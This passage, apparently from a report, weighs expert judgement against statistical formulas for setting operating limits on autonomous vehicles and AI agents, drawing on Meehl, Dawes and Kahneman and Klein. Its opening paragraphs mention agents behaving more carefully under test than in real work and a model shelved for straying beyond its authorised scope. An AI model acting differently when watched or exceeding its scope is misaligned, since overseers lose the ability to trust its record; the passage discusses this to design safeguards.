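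As with vehicles, a new version of an agent can make the old record obsolete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a record as evidence about one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, and Feng and colleagues propose that an agent's certificate should lapse if its model, tools or environment changes. A new version can be less reliable than the last. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and did worse in this respect than its predecessor.

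Starting again from zero takes a long time, though. If the bookkeeping agent makes two purchases a week, 59 approvals take about 30 weeks, so a developer who replaces the model every three months will never see a complete record. An operator can save some time by giving the new version the old requests and comparing its proposals with those that people approved. This works best for single steps, because in a long task the new version may soon reach a situation that the old records don't cover.

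An agent may also behave differently during tests. If it is more careful in tests than in ordinary work, more testing of the same kind will only make the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion. Records from real work help, as do checks that the agent has no part in. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts an agent's success rate as evidence of reliability, but calls for an external check, such as an independent audit, before anyone relies on it for security.

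The same paper proposes letting agents earn authority only up to a fixed ceiling. This is probably the best answer to the worry about testing, because a ceiling enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on predicting how the agent will behave. The bookkeeping agent could earn the right to send routine reminders without asking, but no number of correct payments would let it spend more than \$200.

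## Deciding what experts should set and what data should set

Most systems, like the bookkeeping agent, need some limits that people fix and others that depend on the system's record, so someone has to decide which limits experts should set and which should come from data. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the parole studies of the 1920s. The formulas have mostly done better, but few of the tasks resembled setting a safety limit.

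### People against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 early studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The outcomes predicted included academic success, violence and a return to crime. The models used only part of the information the professionals had, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the models were more accurate in almost every study.

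*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour to compare the accuracy of formulas and people. On average the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate, however experienced the judges were. In Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 studies, the person did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65, nearly half. Grove and colleagues report that formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and people in 6 to 16 percent, depending on the analysis.

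*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even a crude formula can predict better than people do. Dawes compared people with three kinds of formula. The first imitated the people's own past judgements, the second put all the predictors on a common scale and added them with equal weights, and the third was a regression, which computes the weights from known outcomes. The table gives the correlation of each with the true outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

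| Task | People | Model of those people | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not given |

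Equal weights beat the people every time, because several weak clues add up. If $M$ predictors have an average correlation $c$ with the outcome and an average correlation $\rho$ with each other, their sum has a correlation of

$$R = \frac{Mc}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\rho}}$$

with the outcome. Three predictors with $c = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$ reach 0.47 together.

Regression needs enough data to improve on equal weights, and Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 cases per predictor. Regression did better in the psychosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors, or 78 patients per predictor. Equal weights did better in the study of grades, which had nine students per predictor.

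His explanation is that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival.

People are also inconsistent, which is why a model fitted to a person's judgements is usually more accurate than the person. Without waiting for accidents, an operator could ask engineers to rate a few hundred described conditions, such as a wet night at 10 miles per hour, and then set the limits with a formula fitted to their ratings. That should remove the inconsistency in their judgements, but any mistake they all share would remain.

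### Why accidents are different

The studies had outcomes for many similar cases, in conditions that stayed much the same, so they don't establish a general rule that experts should choose the parameters and data should do the rest. Recht (2025) adds in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data.

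Regression can learn from rare events if the data include enough of them. Kahneman and Klein recommend formulas for approving personal loans, partly because defaults are rare and people are poor at spotting them. A bank with 100,000 loans and a default rate of 2 percent has 2,000 defaults to learn from. By contrast, a fleet with the average American road death rate would have about two deaths in 170 million miles, the distance Waymo has reported. Two deaths are too few for regression to weight even one predictor, and the software would have changed many times over that distance.

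The studies also measured how well people and formulas ranked cases. Dawes defends this by arguing that most social decisions, such as choosing students, involve picking the best from a set. Setting an operating limit is different because the operator has to decide whether a condition is safe enough in absolute terms. A formula could rank every road correctly and still have a dangerous threshold.

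Adding up clues can also give badly wrong results in part of the domain. For example, one vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry and up to 40 km/h in rain below 2.5 mm an hour. A formula might add its speed as a share of 70 to the rain as a share of 2.5, and allow totals up to 1. This formula accepts 55 km/h in rain of 0.5 mm an hour, which is 15 km/h too fast, and rejects 40 km/h in rain of 2.4 mm an hour, which is allowed. Simple sums also assume that increasing a parameter always counts in favor of allowing operation or always counts against it. This is false for the drone with the resonant frame, which flies well at low and high rotor speeds but not in between.

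Finally, the meta-analysis left out non-human outcomes such as horse races and the weather, so it is good evidence that people combine clues badly but only indirect evidence about rain limits for a bus.

### When to trust the expert

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. As the biographical article *Paul E. Meehl* recounts, the formula gives someone a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema, but a clinician knows the person has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for the broken leg, which is easy to verify and practically settles the matter. Meehl thought clinicians rarely had such clear facts.

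Vehicle operators may relatively often encounter "broken leg" cases, in which someone knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. A burst water main, a marathon or a recall of faulty lidars can each make a fitted boundary wrong overnight. A supervisor's unease about fog is not such a fact, but it may be a good reason to collect data on fog.

Most expert judgements rely on experience rather than one decisive fact. Kahneman, who studied how intuition fails, and Klein, who studied fire commanders whose intuition worked, agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander's sense that a building will collapse can meet both conditions, but a trader's feeling about a stock meets neither, however confident the trader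 is.

Engineers who set ODD limits meet the conditions for some judgements and not for others:

| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Is the feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance on a wet road | Yes, since it follows from speed and grip | Yes, within seconds of a braking test |
| Sensor range in rain | Mostly, though spray and drop size vary | Yes, if somebody runs the test |
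| Which hazards are missing from the list | Only partly, since roads and road users keep changing | No, because a missing hazard may stay hidden for years |
| Crash rate inside the limit | Partly, until the software or the traffic changes | No, because crashes are too rare |
| Whether an excluded condition was safe | As regular as the condition itself | None, because the vehicle never operates there |

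The case in the last row is the most misleading for the expert. If an engineer bans driving in the rain and no crashes follow, the ban seems to have worked, even if it was unnecessary. Kahneman and Klein describe a worse case of self-confirming judgement, in which an early twentieth-century physician predicted which patients would get typhoid, felt their tongues to check, and infected them because he did not wash his hands.

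The interviews by Heyn et al. suggest that feedback is a problem in practice. Practitioners asked for faster feedback between the people involved so they could check assumptions sooner, and said there was no good way to tell whether a system was still operating in its intended context. This evidence is indirect because the study recorded complaints and did not measure how accurate anyone's limits were.

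An operator can get more useful answers from experts by asking about quantities they can test, such as a stopping gap, instead of crash rates. To find missing hazards, Klein suggests a "premortem", in which the team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Someone might think of the oncoming cyclist, but a short list of reasons doesn't show that the hazard analysis is complete.

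Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for relying on a formula: an adequate set of variables, a reliable outcome to measure, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. A boundary fitted to crashes has too few cases. A boundary fitted to takeovers has more cases but a less reliable outcome, and the next software release could make either boundary obsolete. We therefore have little reason to trust either experts or formulas on rare accidents, so limits on severe failures need a safety margin.

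### The two routes compared

| | Expert-specified boundary | Learned boundary | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hazards | Can exclude a flood before any vehicle has met one | Needs failures or near-failures, which rare hazards seldom supply | Expert |
| Interacting parameters | Covers interactions with a known formula, but people combine many clues badly | Can find others if the log covers the combinations | Learned, given enough data |
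| Consistency | Two panels, or one panel on two days, may choose different limits | The same records and settings can give the same limit every time | Learned |
| Explanation to a regulator | Each limit can have a stated reason that an outsider can dispute | Shows how the limit arose, but often not why a condition is dangerous | Expert |
| Speed of update | One person can close a road today, but a full review takes weeks | A refit takes hours, but the evidence may take months | Expert after one serious event, learned for slow drift |
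| New places | Braking calculations carry over to any similar road | The log may contain nothing like the new place | Expert |
| Commercial pressure | A manager can argue for a looser limit in a meeting | Nobody can argue with the formula, but someone chooses its data and threshold | Neither |
| Accountability | A named person can sign each limit | Responsibility is spread over those who chose the data, method and threshold | Expert, unless one person signs the release |

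Commercial pressure probably needs the most attention, since a learned boundary can look more neutral than it is. A manager who wants more service can lower the threshold or exclude harmless-looking takeovers from the data. A formula makes it harder to bend the rules for a single trip, but an operator can get most of that benefit from either kind of boundary by fixing the inputs and the threshold before anyone sees the result.

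### Combining the two

Dawes describes a dispute in Denver that shows how to divide the work. In 1974 the police wanted a new bullet, opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries, and both sides brought in ballistics experts. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the policy questions from the technical ones. Policymakers chose the criteria, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on these criteria without arguing about policy, and a formula added the ratings with equal weights. The bullet with the highest total was more effective than the standard one and less likely to injure, and everyone accepted it.

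Only eight bullets were not plainly inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight, so the choice of equal weights had a limited effect. Separating the questions was more useful. For a vehicle, the people accountable for harm would decide how much risk is acceptable, engineers would choose and measure the parameters, and a formula would combine them.

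Three designs divide the boundary itself in a similar way.

**Expert exclusions that data cannot override.** The system follows a learned boundary except in conditions that experts have banned, such as moving water on the road. This reduces false inclusions from hazards the experts know about, but not from those they forgot. A ban that nobody reviews can also become a permanent false exclusion. The kernel method of Christensen and colleagues guarantees exclusion only for the individual points that engineers list, so if they ban a whole range of conditions, they need to check that the fitted boundary excludes all of it.

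A learned boundary can be placed inside an expert one, so that the system operates only where both allow it. Suppose the expert boundary admits 4 percent of unsafe conditions and the learned one admits 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would admit only 0.2 percent. But a log contains only trips that the expert's rule allowed, so the two boundaries may miss the same unsafe conditions, and in the worst case the combination still admits 4 percent. The combination can also reject more safe conditions. If the two boundaries reject 10 and 8 percent of safe conditions separately, together they reject between 10 and 18 percent.

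An algorithm can use operating data to propose changes that people then approve or reject. For example, it might propose raising the rain limit after trips near that limit have gone well, or adding a restriction after a cluster of takeovers. This reduces false exclusions that would otherwise last because nobody was checking for them, and it can catch some false inclusions. It doesn't help with conditions for which there are no data, and it adds the risk that people approve proposals without thinking. The practitioners whom Heyn et al. interviewed wanted a similar tool, one that would take requirements and test cases and propose a suitable ODD.

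For a system that could kill someone, it makes sense to combine fixed bans, a learned boundary inside the one experts set, and human approval for any widening.

### What happens when people can overrule a model

Human approval helps only if people overrule the model in the right cases. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, but warn that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. In a recent example of weak review, Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

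People who override a recommendation often make the outcome worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied job tests at 15 firms and found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with worse employees on average. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

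Some evidence also favours overrides. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-welfare hotline where a fault sometimes caused staff to see the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. So people may be better at noticing that a model has broken down than at improving on one that works.

None of these studies involved vehicles or decisions quite like setting a boundary. An operator could reasonably let any supervisor tighten a limit at once, but require anyone who wants to loosen one to name a specific fact that the model lacks and that someone else can verify. The operator should also record how overrides turn out, since Dawes warns against judging by anecdote. He describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever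 outperformed it.

### Questions for setting a limit

Someone who has to set a particular limit can ask these questions in order:

1. How severe is a failure? If it could kill someone, experts should set an outer limit first, and good results alone should not move it. If people can easily undo the harm, data can do more of the work from the start.
2. How much exposure exists? Count the failures and near-failures in that condition as well as the distance. With fewer than about 15 for each parameter, use a calculation, a dedicated test or equal weights instead of a fitted model. (This borrows Dawes's ratio but counts events, because uneventful kilometres say little about which parameter matters.)
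3. Can the system sense the condition or look it up? If not, replace it with something the system can check, or exclude the wider class of conditions.
4. How fast does the condition change? If it changes faster than evidence accumulates, a fitted limit will always be out of date. If it changes faster than the vehicle can react, the limit needs a margin or the vehicle has to stay away.

The figures below are invented, apart from the number of lane entries.

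| | Heavy rain, conductorless shuttle | Night driving, large city fleet | Closed freeway lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Could kill a cyclist | Could kill a pedestrian | Could kill a road worker |
| Exposure | 60 loops a year | A third of a million km a week | Eleven known entries in autumn 2026 |
| Sensing | Rain gauge, with a delay | Clock and light sensor | Map for planned closures, cameras for the rest |
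| Speed of change | Minutes | Slow and predictable | Minutes, often without notice |
| Who sets the limit | Experts, using track tests | Data, inside an expert limit | Experts, with data to test the detector |

The shuttle would need about five years of supervised service to complete 299 loops in heavy rain, and its software would change long before then. Engineers could do 299 braking runs on a wetted track in two weeks, at 30 a day. They should therefore set the limit from the braking calculation and those tests, with a margin for the gauge's delay. They can later use service records to check whether the limit is too strict, but only for rain just below it.

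Night driving suits a learned limit much better. If the fleet has two near-failures per million km, it will record about 35 a year at night, enough to fit roughly two parameters, such as street lighting and speed. Experts should still rule out unlit roads where the car can't stop within the range of its sensors. Other fleets may not have enough data to learn a night-time limit. The Michigan shuttle ran only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., so it had no night-time service records, and its operators would have to start from expert judgement and supervised trials.

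Experts should set a fixed ban on entering closed lanes, since this rule doesn't need to be learned from data. Engineers do need data from supervised encounters to test whether the car recognises closures in time, and to choose how high the detector's confidence must be before the car slows down. If that threshold is too low, the car will brake for cones on the shoulder, which can be dangerous on a freeway. If the car can't recognise unplanned closures reliably enough, the operator has to exclude the freeways where they occur.
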